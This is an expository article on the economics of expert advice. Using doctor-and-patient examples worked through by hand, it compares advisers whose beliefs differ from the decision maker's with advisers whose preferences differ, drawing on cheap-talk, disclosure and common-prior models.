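# Differences of opinion versus differences of preference in expert advice

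## Advisers who believe differently and advisers who want differently

People who lack the knowledge to decide well often turn to an expert, as patients turn to doctors and investors to brokers. The expert's recommendation can still be wrong for them. Economists who study advice trace such recommendations to two sources. The adviser may want something different from what the person who has to live with the decision wants, which is a difference of preference, or may believe something different about the facts, which is a difference of opinion.

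A patient with a worn knee could hear the same recommendation, to have an operation, from two doctors with different reasons for giving it. The first earns a fee for every operation and leans towards surgery even when she expects exercises to do slightly better. The second draws a fixed salary and recommends the operation because she thinks it helps far more people than it does. She would choose it for her own knee.

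If both doctors knew exactly how the knee would fare with and without surgery, the salaried doctor would choose as the patient would, but the fee-earning doctor would still favour surgery in close cases. A difference of preference is therefore one that would remain even if both people knew all the facts. Two people have a difference of opinion when they hold different beliefs about the facts but would make the same choice if they knew them. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) gives the example of a firm that must pick one of two technologies. Every employee wants the better one, but they disagree about which it is.

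The remedies differ too. Moving the fee-earning doctor onto a salary removes her reason to favour surgery, but it does nothing to change the advice of a salaried colleague who believes in surgery. Good data on past operations might change the colleague's mind, whereas the fee-earner may already know the data. A rule that makes doctors declare their financial interests would warn patients about the fee-earner but reassure them about the salaried doctor, who has none to declare.

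### The parts of a model of advice

Formal models reduce the case to a few elements. The *state of the world*, written θ, is the unknown fact that the right decision depends on. In the knee example, θ is the degree of treatment that would suit this patient best, on a scale from 0 (exercises at home) to 1 (a full joint replacement). The *decision maker* is the person who bears the consequences, here the patient, and the *adviser* is the better-informed party. Someone then chooses an action a on the same scale. The usual measure of how badly the action turns out is *quadratic loss*, (a − θ)², under which a miss twice as large produces four times the loss. A person with this loss who is unsure about θ does best to choose its expected value. Their expected loss is then the variance of their beliefs about θ, which measures their remaining uncertainty.

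An adviser with a difference of preference has the loss (a − θ − b)² instead. The number b is the adviser's bias. Whatever the facts are, the adviser's ideal action is b higher than the decision maker's. An adviser with a difference of opinion has the same loss as the decision maker but a different *prior*, the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence at issue. If we measure the state from the decision maker's expectation, her prior mean is 0 and the adviser's is some other number μ.

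Before any evidence arrives, an adviser with b = 0.1 and an adviser with μ = 0.1 prefer the same action. Once everyone knows θ, the first still wants 0.1 more than the decision maker does, while the second agrees with the decision maker. Most real decisions are made between these two points, when the adviser and the decision maker have both seen an imperfect signal. The gap between the actions they then prefer is the *interim bias*. It stays at b for the adviser with different preferences, but shrinks as the evidence improves for the adviser with different beliefs.

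The rules of communication matter as much as the motives. *Cheap talk* is advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can check. Under *verifiable disclosure* an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats the two as the ends of a range, since in practice people can misreport what they know but pay something for it, whether through the risk of an audit, the labour of cooking the figures or plain dislike of lying. The two extremes can produce opposite results when the conflict of interest is large. Cheap talk then conveys nothing at all. Under verifiable disclosure everything may come out, because a patient who knows that the doctor holds a scan will read her silence as a sign that the scan argues against surgery, and a doctor with anything better than the worst possible scan will therefore show it. (The argument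 fails if the patient cannot tell whether a scan exists.)

The decision maker may also skip the conversation and let the adviser decide, with no power to overrule. That is *delegation*.

### A known bias, with advice and with delegation

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is economists' standard benchmark for a difference of preference. In its model, a better-informed adviser sends a message to a decision maker, who then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that in equilibrium the adviser in effect divides the possible states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and provides a correct proof, so the theorem stands.

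The coarseness is easiest to explain in the uniform-quadratic case, where θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the adviser observes it exactly, and both sides know b. With b = 0.1, a doctor who saw θ = 0.5 would say 0.6 if the patient believed every figure, because 0.6 is what she wants done. But the patient knows about the fee and would subtract 0.1. The doctor, foreseeing this, would say 0.7, and so on until exact figures mean nothing. A vague message can remain credible because the doctor can exaggerate only by jumping to the next message up, which may overshoot even what she wants.

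The number of messages that survive can be calculated, and the numbers from here to the end of the table are new calculations from this set-up. Suppose the doctor says "low" when her observation is below x and "high" when it is above x. A patient who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of the lower interval, x/2, and one who hears "high" does best to choose the middle of the upper interval, (1 + x)/2. A doctor who observes exactly x must be indifferent between the two messages, so her ideal action, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between those two actions. This gives x = 0.3. The patient therefore chooses 0.15 or 0.65, each 0.25 away from the 0.4 that the doctor at the border would like.

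A third message does not fit, because the same indifference condition makes each interval 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Three intervals would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if L is 0.

Within an interval of length L, the leftover variance is L²/12, so the patient's expected loss with advice is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. The exact value is 1/48 + 0.01, where 1/48 is the loss from two equal intervals and 0.01 is the extra loss because the bias makes the intervals unequal. Without advice, the patient's expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If the patient lets the doctor decide, the doctor always chooses θ + 0.1 and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01, about a third of the loss with advice.

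When the patient keeps the decision, the bias does not push the patient towards surgery on average. The average action is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which equals the average state. The patient corrects for the fee, but the advice is less detailed as a result. The doctor is also worse off, with an expected loss of about 0.041 under advice compared with zero under delegation.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
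|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

The table uses the most informative equilibrium in each row, which favours advice most. Delegation is still better for the decision maker until b reaches about 0.29, and the adviser can convey nothing once b reaches 0.25. So in this example, whenever the adviser can convey any information, the decision maker would do better to delegate the decision.

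Wouter Dessein made the general point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision maker should prefer delegation to cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a right of veto typically leaves her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

Two later results limit Dessein's conclusion. In the uniform-quadratic example, Kartik found that advice can beat delegation however large the conflict, once lying harms the adviser enough, and the harm need not be very great. The second result applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to have an operation. *Accept or Reject* shows that in these decisions an uninformed decision maker gets the same outcome from informative cheap talk as from delegation. The adviser recommends acceptance whenever she favours it, and although some of the cases she recommends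 are rather poor, enough are good that the decision maker still does best to accept. The advantage of delegation at small biases therefore depends on there being intermediate actions that coarse advice would miss.

A difference of opinion also has no effect in the benchmark, because the adviser observes θ exactly. If the salaried doctor could do that, she would report the truth despite her high prior opinion of surgery, the patient would believe her, and the patient would be no worse off letting her decide. Opinions matter only when the evidence leaves some uncertainty about θ, and a modeller then has to decide whether two people may start from different priors.

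### Why economists usually assume a common prior

Game theorists have usually assumed a *common prior*, meaning that everyone starts from the same probabilities and beliefs differ later only because people have received different information. This assumption is also called the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

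Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people share a prior and their probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have quite different kinds of private information. Common knowledge is a strong condition, which requires that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

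The proof represents each person's information as a division of the possible states into cells. Each person learns only which of their cells contains the true state. Let P be the smallest set of states that contains the true state and is made up of whole cells from either person's division. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for the event A is q₁, then that probability is q₁ in each of that person's cells inside P. So the part of each cell that belongs to A has q₁ times the probability of the cell. Summing over these cells shows that the part of P that belongs to A has q₁ times the probability of P. The same sum over the second person's cells gives q₂ times the probability of P. Both sums give the probability of the same set under the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

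Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives a case with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, in which the event is {1, 4}. The first person can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and the second only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or is 4. If the true state is 1, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. But the second person cannot rule out state 3, in which the first would be unsure whether the second's figure was 1/3 or 1. The second therefore does not know that the first knows the second's figure, so the figures are not common knowledge and the disagreement can stand.

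The theorem implies that a doctor and patient who share a prior, trust each other, and keep exchanging and revising their probabilities must end up agreeing. If they continue to disagree openly, one of these assumptions is false, and a modeller who insists on the common prior has to blame the doctor's dishonesty or somebody's faulty reasoning. Such a model cannot represent the salaried doctor in the opening example, who is honest and simply holds a different opinion.

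Aumann himself had doubts about the premise. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities", and he allowed that this might be evidence against Harsanyi. He did not think it conclusive, because people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic errors like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented.

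Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which underlies much of economics, derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) argued for allowing different priors by asking why economists accepted that utilities are personal but did not accept the same of probabilities. Savage himself granted in 1954, in a passage quoted in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015), that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence about the same proposition. Aumann generally supported the common prior, but he conceded in 1987 that the Bayesian approach does not logically imply it.

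The main objection to Morris is that a modeller free to choose everyone's priors could account for almost any behaviour after the fact. Mailath and Samuelson (2019) complain in *Learning under Diverse World Views* that models with different priors impose "virtually no discipline" on how one person's beliefs relate to another's. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, which follows Morris here, is an attempt to show that dropping the common-prior assumption does not mean that anything can happen. In the study of advice, the objection is much weaker when the modeller states both priors at the outset and lets both people know them, as Che and Kartik do. The difference μ is then one number, as b is in the benchmark, and the model's predictions are no less precise.

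Hanson (2006) argues that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose the salaried doctor thinks highly of surgery only because she trained at a hospital full of surgeons, and she accepts that where she trained has no bearing on whether surgery works. It is hard to see how she could reasonably remain so optimistic. This is a serious argument about what rational people may believe, but the doctor's prior affects the advice she gives her patient whether or not she could defend it.

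### Different priors and different information

A doctor's optimism may look like a prior but actually rest on evidence the patient has not seen. Priors and evidence call for opposite responses, and a coin example of Aumann's shows a disagreement that comes entirely from evidence and ends when the two people talk. Both start out treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

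Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail arrives at 2/3, as does someone who has seen a single head, so neither can tell from the other's figure how much evidence it is based on. Each may then reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. By Aumann's theorem, they will still reach the same probability if they keep exchanging their revised figures.

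Two people can also start with different priors (the numbers here are again a fresh calculation). One starts as before, at 1/2. The other has seen no tosses but starts as confident in heads as if two heads had already come up, which puts the chance at 3/4. Both then watch the same two tosses, one head and one tail. The first stays at 1/2 and the second comes down to 2/3. They have nothing left to tell each other, and they still disagree. Conversation alone does not reduce a difference in priors, but more evidence does. After a hundred tosses that both have watched, half of them heads, the second person is at about 0.51. By contrast, someone who collects a commission on every bet on heads could watch all hundred tosses, form the right belief and still recommend heads.

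If a doctor is enthusiastic about a knee treatment because of two hundred knees she has followed for years, her recommendation reflects those cases, and the patient should move towards her view even without seeing the records. If her enthusiasm comes from her prior, the patient could have predicted much of it before she looked at the knee, and should give weight only to what the examination added. A doctor may also share the patient's prior but trust her own examination more than it deserves, which is *overconfidence*. The patient cannot tell from the recommendation alone which of these explains it. Asking the doctor what she has seen and how her past patients fared at least gives them both some evidence to weigh.

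## How a difference in prior belief compares with a difference in preference

A patient who asks a doctor for evidence relies on her having looked for it and being willing to show it. Che and Kartik built their model of advice around these two steps. They begin with an adviser who differs from the decision maker only in opinion, then add a difference of preference. This lets them directly compare the salaried doctor who believes in surgery with the doctor who earns a fee for it.

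### Finding a signal and reading it

In this model the best treatment θ can be any number, positive or negative. Zero is the treatment the patient expects to be best, and higher numbers mean more surgery. The patient and the doctor both believe θ is normally distributed with variance σ₀², but the patient believes the mean is 0 and the doctor believes it is μ. Each knows what the other believes.

The doctor then chooses her effort e, which is the probability that she finds a signal s. The signal equals θ plus a random error with variance σ₁². Effort lowers her payoff, and each further increase lowers it by more than the last. The patient sees neither her effort nor whether she found a signal. If she has a signal, she can show it or claim to have none, but she cannot fake one. The patient then chooses the treatment. Che and Kartik rule out payments that depend on effort or results, so the doctor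 works only because she cares which treatment the patient chooses.

Anyone who sees the signal takes a weighted average of it and their prior mean. The weight on the signal is ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), which is close to 1 when the signal is precise. The patient therefore wants the action ρs. The doctor wants ρs + (1 − ρ)μ + b, where b is her preference bias. The difference between the two is the interim bias:

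B = (1 − ρ)μ + b

Numerical examples from here on are new calculations unless a source is named. If both variances are 1, then ρ = 1/2. A salaried doctor with μ = 1 and a fee-earning doctor with b = 0.5 then both have an interim bias of 0.5, meaning that each wants 0.5 more surgery than the patient does, whatever the signal is.

As with the coin tosses, more evidence helps distinguish the two cases. After n independent signals of this quality, the prior has a weight of 1/(1 + n), so the gap between doctor and patient is μ/(1 + n) + b. For the salaried doctor, the gap is 0.5 after one signal, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after ninety-nine, while for the fee-earning doctor it stays at 0.5. A gap that persists as shared evidence accumulates suggests a difference of preference, if both people have seen all the evidence and agree on how reliable it is.

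### What the adviser keeps back

Because the doctor may really have found nothing, she can hide a signal without the patient being sure that she has done so.

Suppose the patient will choose action a if the doctor shows nothing. If she shows s, the patient chooses ρs, which is B lower than she would like. She does better by withholding s if a is closer to her ideal than ρs is. For positive B, this happens when ρs lies between a − 2B and a, so she withholds every signal between (a − 2B)/ρ and a/ρ.

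She therefore hides moderately unfavourable evidence but shows very unfavourable evidence. Take B = 0.5 and suppose the patient would choose −0.15 after silence. If the signal puts the patient's best estimate at −0.5, the doctor wants the action 0. Silence leads to an action closer to 0 than disclosure does, so she hides the signal. If the signal puts the estimate at −2, she wants −1.5. Silence would lead to far more surgery than even she wants, so she shows the signal.

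The patient knows this and adjusts. After silence, the patient's best action is a weighted average of 0, for the case in which the doctor found nothing, and the expected value of the hidden evidence, for the case in which she found something and hid it. The weights are the probabilities of the two cases. Which evidence is worth hiding depends in turn on the action that follows silence. Che and Kartik prove that exactly one action is consistent with both conditions, and that it lies on the opposite side of zero from the doctor's bias. They call this adverse inference from silence the *prejudicial effect*, and it applies equally to a doctor who found nothing and one who is hiding a scan. The effect grows with the interim bias and with how likely the patient thinks it is that the doctor found something. With both variances at 1 and B = 0.5, a patient who thinks the doctor finds a signal half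 the time chooses −0.15 after silence. If the patient thinks she finds one nine times in ten, the action is −0.59.

This part of the analysis depends only on B and the expected effort, so it is the same for the salaried and the fee-earning doctor. Both hide the same signals, and the patient distrusts their silence equally. But the doctors differ in how often they expect to hide a signal. With e = 0.5, the fee-earning doctor expects to hide about 37% of the signals she finds, and the patient, who shares her prior, expects the same. The salaried doctor expects to hide only about 17%, because she thinks most of the evidence will support her.

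### Why the adviser looks for evidence

The salaried doctor's confidence in what the evidence will show affects how hard she searches for it. This effect is easiest to isolate when everyone can see whatever she finds, because she then cannot hide results and no one suspects her of doing so.

Without a signal the patient chooses 0, while the doctor's ideal, given her beliefs, is μ + b. Her expected loss is the variance of her beliefs plus the square of that distance, or σ₀² + (μ + b)². With a signal, the variance falls to σ₀²σ₁²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) and the distance becomes the interim bias, so her loss is the smaller variance plus B². Subtracting one loss from the other gives the gain from finding a signal:

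reduction in variance + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρbμ

The reduction in variance is the benefit that any adviser who cares about the decision gets from better information. The term in μ² is the *persuasion motive*. A doctor with μ above 0 thinks the patient will choose too little surgery, and expects a signal to correct this. The last term, which contains the product of b and μ, is zero for an adviser who has only one of the two biases.

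With both variances at 1, a signal cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5. The salaried doctor with μ = 1 and b = 0 gains 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 from finding it. The fee-earning doctor with b = 0.5 and μ = 0 gains 0.5, the same as an adviser with no bias, and raising her b to 10 would not change her gain. Because she shares the patient's prior, she expects the evidence to leave the patient's choice, on average, as far from what she wants as it was before.

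Suppose effort e costs the doctor e², so she raises it until the marginal cost, 2e, equals the gain. The salaried doctor then finds a signal with probability 0.625 and the fee-earning doctor with probability 0.25. The patient's expected loss is about 0.69 with the salaried doctor and 0.875 with the fee-earning doctor, even though both would disagree with the patient equally over any given signal.

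The salaried doctor expects a signal to move the patient's estimate from 0 to 0.5 on average, but the patient expects no change on average and thinks the signal will lower the doctor's estimate. The patient therefore thinks the doctor works hard because she is wrong about what she will find. The patient benefits anyway, because the signal is equally informative whichever prior is right.

When the doctor sees the signal privately, she has a further reason to search, because a patient who hears nothing may suspect her of hiding a signal. If the patient thinks each doctor finds a signal half the time, this motive adds at least 0.31 to the salaried doctor's gain and at least 0.17 to the fee-earning doctor's. A difference of preference can therefore raise effort, but only through the patient's suspicion, which arises because the doctor does hide some signals. Both this motive and the persuasion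 motive depend on the patient making the decision, since a doctor who decides for herself doesn't need to convince anyone.

### Which adviser to choose

If the doctor's effort were fixed, the patient would do best with a like-minded doctor, who would show everything she found. Che and Kartik prove that when the doctor chooses how hard to work, some doctor with a different opinion is strictly better than a like-minded one. A doctor with a larger difference of opinion works harder but hides more of what she finds. Their proof shows that the extra work is worth more than the lost evidence, at least for small differences.

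When μ is small enough, the benefit of the extra effort from the persuasion motive exceeds the harm from withheld signals, because the harm shrinks faster as μ falls. The range of withheld signals is 2B/ρ wide, and a patient who misses one of them ends up at most 2B away from the action it would have supported. Under quadratic loss, the harm is roughly the square of that distance times the width of the range, so it falls with the cube of B. The extra effort falls only with the square of μ. Cutting μ to a tenth therefore divides the benefit by a hundred and the harm by a thousand.

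For a small difference of preference, there is no persuasion term, only the motive to avoid suspicion. As the bias shrinks, the benefit of that motive also falls with the cube of the bias, so neither effect is necessarily larger. Che and Kartik give a numerical example in which the prior variance is 0.5, the signal's error variance is 1 and the cost of effort is e²/(1 − e). The patient's welfare first falls as b moves away from 0 and later rises. It exceeds its level with a like-minded adviser only when b is about 1.4, roughly two standard deviations of the patient's prior. The example shows that a small preference bias can be harmful, but it does not establish where the turning point would be for other parameters.

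The argument for a different opinion also shows only that some difference helps, not that a large one does. When signals are public, the patient in the basic model would want the doctor with the most extreme opinion available, but that conclusion fails if the patient tends to dismiss surprising evidence. Che and Kartik consider a patient with confirmation bias, who is more likely to ignore a signal the further it is from what the patient expected. They also consider a rational patient who is unsure of the doctor's competence and takes a surprising result as a sign of bad work. In both cases, a doctor with extreme views expects to be ignored and so has less reason to search.

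A doctor with different views may also demand more money, because she works harder and likes the resulting decisions less. Che and Kartik show that when evidence is public or perfectly precise, the patient still does best to choose a doctor with a somewhat different opinion if either the patient cares more about the decision, relative to money, than the doctor does, or the doctor believes the patient would otherwise consult someone closer to the patient's own view.

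Che and Kartik offer one piece of evidence from practice, a simple regression in which the majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. They interpret the added length as extra effort to persuade a divided audience. They do not report the regression's figures. Length is also a poor measure of effort here, because a case that divides the court may be more complicated, and a majority may need extra pages to answer the dissents.

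### Zealots and skeptics

An adviser can have both biases. A doctor who earns a fee for surgery may also believe that surgery works, or may doubt it. Che and Kartik call an adviser a *zealot* if she expects the evidence to move the decision in the direction of her preference bias, and a *skeptic* if she doubts that it will. The term 2ρbμ in the gain from a signal is positive for the zealot and negative for the skeptic. The table gives the gain for a publicly observed signal when both variances are 1.

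| Doctor | b | μ | Interim bias | Gain from a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Believes in surgery, no fee | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Earns a fee, shares the patient's prior | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Earns a larger fee and believes in surgery (zealot) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Earns a larger fee and doubts surgery (skeptic) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Believes in surgery, earns more without it | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

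Quadratic loss explains the pattern. The zealot starts far from the decision she wants and expects the evidence to close part of a large gap, and each step towards her ideal is worth more when the gap is large. The skeptic expects the evidence to push the patient away from surgery, which would cost her money. If her b were 2 instead of 1, her gain would be −0.75, and she would pay to prevent a public test from taking place. (With a private test she could hide a bad result, so she would still have some reason to run it.)

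The zealot works harder than the skeptic, but her interim bias is three times as large, so she also hides a range of evidence three times as wide. The patient therefore should not always prefer her. Che and Kartik's clear ranking applies only to advisers who have the same interim bias and whose opinions do not lean against it, so it excludes the skeptic. Among those advisers, the patient does better with the one whose difference of opinion is larger, because she searches harder and hides no more for a given level of expected effort.

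The last row of the table shows the extreme case. If a doctor believes in surgery but earns more from other treatments, her two biases can exactly cancel each other once a signal arrives. She then wants what the patient wants, so she has nothing to hide, but she still expects the evidence to prove her right and searches harder than a like-minded doctor. In general, her extra gain is ρ²μ². To find such a doctor, the patient would need to know both of her biases quite precisely, and the supply of suitable advisers is presumably limited.

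### What each side expects the evidence to do to the other

The persuasion motive does not depend on normal distributions. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, consider two people who have different priors, know each other's priors and agree on how a test works. They prove that, under certain conditions, each person expects a more informative test to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to their own prior estimate.

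For example, a doctor might think there is a 90% chance that surgery is the better treatment for a knee, while the patient thinks the chance is 50%. A test gives the right answer three times in four, whichever treatment is better. The doctor puts the probability of a result in favour of surgery at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.7. That result would raise the patient's estimate to 75%, and the opposite result would lower it to 25%. The doctor expects the patient's estimate to average 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%, or 60%, after the test. The patient thinks the two results are equally likely. A result in favour of surgery would raise the doctor's estimate to about 96%, and the opposite result would lower it to 75%, so the patient expects it to average about 86%. With a perfect test, the doctor would expect the patient's estimate to rise to 90% on average, and the patient would expect the doctor's to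 fall to 50% on average.

Both people also expect the test to narrow their disagreement, which starts at 40 percentage points. The doctor expects it to shrink to 30 points and the patient to about 36. But a result against surgery would widen it to 50 points, with the doctor at 75% and the patient at 25%.

The same reasoning explains why the fee-earning doctor has no persuasion motive. People who reason correctly cannot expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have moved it. A doctor who shares the patient's prior must therefore expect the patient's estimate to stay the same on average, even though she would like it to rise.

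With only two possible states, the theorem needs no further conditions. With more states, Kartik and colleagues require one person to be consistently more optimistic, meaning that for any two states, that person gives higher odds to the better one than the other person does. Higher test results must favour higher states in the same way. The theorem can fail otherwise. Suppose the benefit of an operation is 0, 1 or 2. The doctor thinks it tends to fail or work wonders and gives these values probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, for an average of 0.95. The patient expects something in between, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15 and an average of 1.10. A test that reveals only whether the benefit is 2 would move the patient's estimate to 2 if it is and to about 0.94 if it is not. Because the doctor gives a benefit of 2 a probability of 0.40, she expects the test to raise the patient's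 estimate to about 1.36 on average, even further above her own.

Two people who start with the same prior can also end up in this position if one has private information. A doctor who has hidden a bad scan knows that the patient's estimate is too high, and she expects any further evidence to lower it. This bears on whether the patient should get a second opinion. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, study advisers who want the patient's estimate to be higher, or lower, whatever the truth is. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, adding a second adviser does not change what the first one reveals. If hiding evidence is costly, for instance because of possible fines, adding a second adviser makes the first reveal more, because the second is likely to undo the benefit of hiding it.

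But if showing evidence is costly, Kartik and colleagues find that the patient can end up worse off with two advisers than with one, even when the advisers have opposite biases. A doctor may stay silent although the patient will think worse of surgery than her evidence warrants, because she expects the other doctor's evidence to correct the impression and spare her the cost. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) finds a similar problem in the search for evidence, where each expert collects less when the others collect more. The decision maker may therefore prefer to ask just one biased expert even when others are available. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) attributes this result to experts free riding on one another's work.

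### Advisers biased against the likely decision

In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who shares the patient's prior is equally useful whether her preference bias is towards surgery or against it. The direction of the bias can matter in other settings. *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a *contrarian* adviser, whose preference bias is against the decision the decision maker would take without advice, with a *conformist*, whose bias is towards it. If a patient is inclined to have surgery, a doctor who prefers exercises for reasons of her own is a contrarian.

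They find that the contrarian is better when advisers can acquire only coarse information, because she acquires more of it on average. She is also better when advisers can hide evidence but not falsify it, because she has less incentive to hide unfavourable evidence. In the knee example, hiding a scan that favours surgery would gain her little if the patient was going to choose surgery anyway. When the adviser is fully informed or can easily acquire fine information, the answer depends on the shape of the prior. For symmetric priors, the conformist is better if the prior has one peak and the contrarian is better if it has two. Playing devil's advocate is therefore not generally useful in an adviser with a preference bias.

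Yes-or-no decisions also change the comparison, as Che and Kartik acknowledge. In a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv (2007), the best additional juror is usually one with an extreme bias against the decision maker's initial leaning. That juror already expects the worse of two outcomes, so public evidence can only help them. When treatment comes in degrees, evidence can also push the decision further from what such a person wants, which is why b drops out of the gain from a public signal.

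Dur and Swank (2005) found that, again with only two options, an open-minded adviser values information more than one who leans strongly to one side. A decision maker with no initial leaning should then choose an equally open-minded adviser, contrary to Che and Kartik's result. However, Van den Steen (2004) found a persuasion effect with binary decisions. So for a patient choosing between an operation and no operation, it is hard to say in general whether a doctor with a different opinion would search harder for information.

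### Advisers who dislike open disagreement

The doctors so far care about the treatment the patient ends up with. Some advisers may care more about appearing to agree with the person they advise, either to keep the relationship pleasant or to gain more authority. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) studies an adviser who may or may not already have a signal. An adviser who has one decides whether to show it, aiming to minimise the disagreement that the decision maker perceives. The paper measures that disagreement by how far apart their opinions would be if both had the adviser's information.

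If the two people are equally sure of their priors, this adviser shows every signal. Any signal narrows the gap between their opinions by the same amount, so she has no reason to hide one. Che and Kartik's adviser with a different opinion would hide some of the same signals because she wants to influence the decision.

The less sure a person is of their prior, the further evidence moves their estimate. In one of the paper's examples, the decision maker's prior mean is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the adviser's is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The signal's error has a standard deviation of 1.5. A signal of about −0.54 would bring both estimates to about −0.17 and leave no disagreement. Signals further from −0.54 in either direction leave the two estimates further apart, so the adviser shows signals within a certain distance of −0.54 and hides the more extreme ones, which could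 matter most for the decision.

Khalmetski and colleagues find that a decision maker learns more from such an adviser when the two have prior means that are further apart. When they are known to differ, even an uninformed adviser's silence reminds the decision maker of the disagreement, which makes silence less attractive to the adviser. This result does not depend on effort, which the model leaves out. However, the adviser prefers to talk to someone whose opinion is close to her own, so advisers who choose their audiences will tend to end up with the people who learn least from them.

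An extension of Che and Kartik's disclosure model allows priors of unequal strength. When the adviser is less sure of her prior than the decision maker, she hides signals in a middle range and shows the extreme ones, and the decision maker learns more from her if their prior means are close. The decision maker also learns more if the adviser is much less sure of her prior, because her view then follows the evidence and she wants the decision maker's view to follow it too. When the adviser is more sure of her prior than the decision maker, the model can have several equilibria, some with opposite predictions about which adviser is more informative.

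## Experts who misjudge how good their own information is

A doctor and a patient may want the same outcome and start from the same prior but still disagree about how reliable the doctor's reading of a scan is. Suppose the doctor trusts her reading completely, while the patient has heard that such readings are often wrong and would give this one only partial weight. They then want different treatments after the same scan. The doctor also knows that the patient will discount what she says, which gives her a reason to overstate it.

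Kawamura's *Confidence and competence in communication* (2015) adds disagreement about the reliability of the adviser's information to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Kawamura calls an adviser overconfident if she thinks her information is more reliable than the decision maker does, and underconfident if she thinks it is less reliable. He uses the decision maker's view as the benchmark only for convenience. The model requires that the two disagree and know it, and the adviser may well be the one who is right.

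Admati and Pfleiderer (2004) had already studied overconfidence in *Broadcasting Opinions with an Overconfident Sender*, where a well-meaning sender broadcasts one of a fixed number of messages to an audience. Overconfidence makes the messages less informative in some cases but improves communication in others, either because it rules out less informative equilibria or because broadcasting is costly. An earlier version, *Noisytalk.com* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2001), reports that an overconfident sender tends to exaggerate and sends extreme messages more often. Kawamura lets the adviser use as many messages as remain credible, and adds underconfidence and preference bias.

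### How the same signal leads to different choices

The best treatment for the knee, θ, is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The doctor's scan gives her a signal σ, also between 0 and 1. The signal either equals θ or is a random number unrelated to the knee, and nobody can tell which. The patient thinks the signal is right with probability p, and the doctor thinks it is right with probability c. Each knows the other's estimate.

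If the signal is worthless, the best guess is still 1/2, the average of the prior. The patient would therefore give the signal a weight of p and the prior average a weight of 1 − p. The doctor does the same with c, and adds her preference bias b if she has one. Their preferred actions are:

patient: pσ + (1 − p)/2

doctor: cσ + (1 − c)/2 + b

The interim bias is the difference between what the doctor and the patient want after a signal σ, which is (c − p)(σ − 1/2) + b. This gap was the same for every signal in Che and Kartik's model, but here it depends on the signal and can change direction. Suppose the doctor is certain of her reading (c = 1), the patient thinks it is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and there is no fee (b = 0). After a signal of 0.9, the doctor wants 0.9 and the patient wants 0.74. After a signal of 0.1, the doctor wants 0.1 and the patient wants 0.26. After a signal of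 0.5, they both want 0.5.

Setting the gap to zero gives the signal on which the two agree:

σ̂ = 1/2 − b/(c − p)

Kawamura calls the signal at which the doctor and patient want the same amount of surgery the *agreement type*, since game theorists call a person's private information their type. Without a preference bias, it lies at 1/2. If the same overconfident doctor has a bias of b = 0.1 from her fee, it moves to 0.25, so she wants more surgery than the patient after any signal above 0.25 and less after any signal below it. A large enough fee moves the agreement type off the scale, and the doctor then wants more surgery whatever the scan shows.

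### Why overconfident advisers exaggerate

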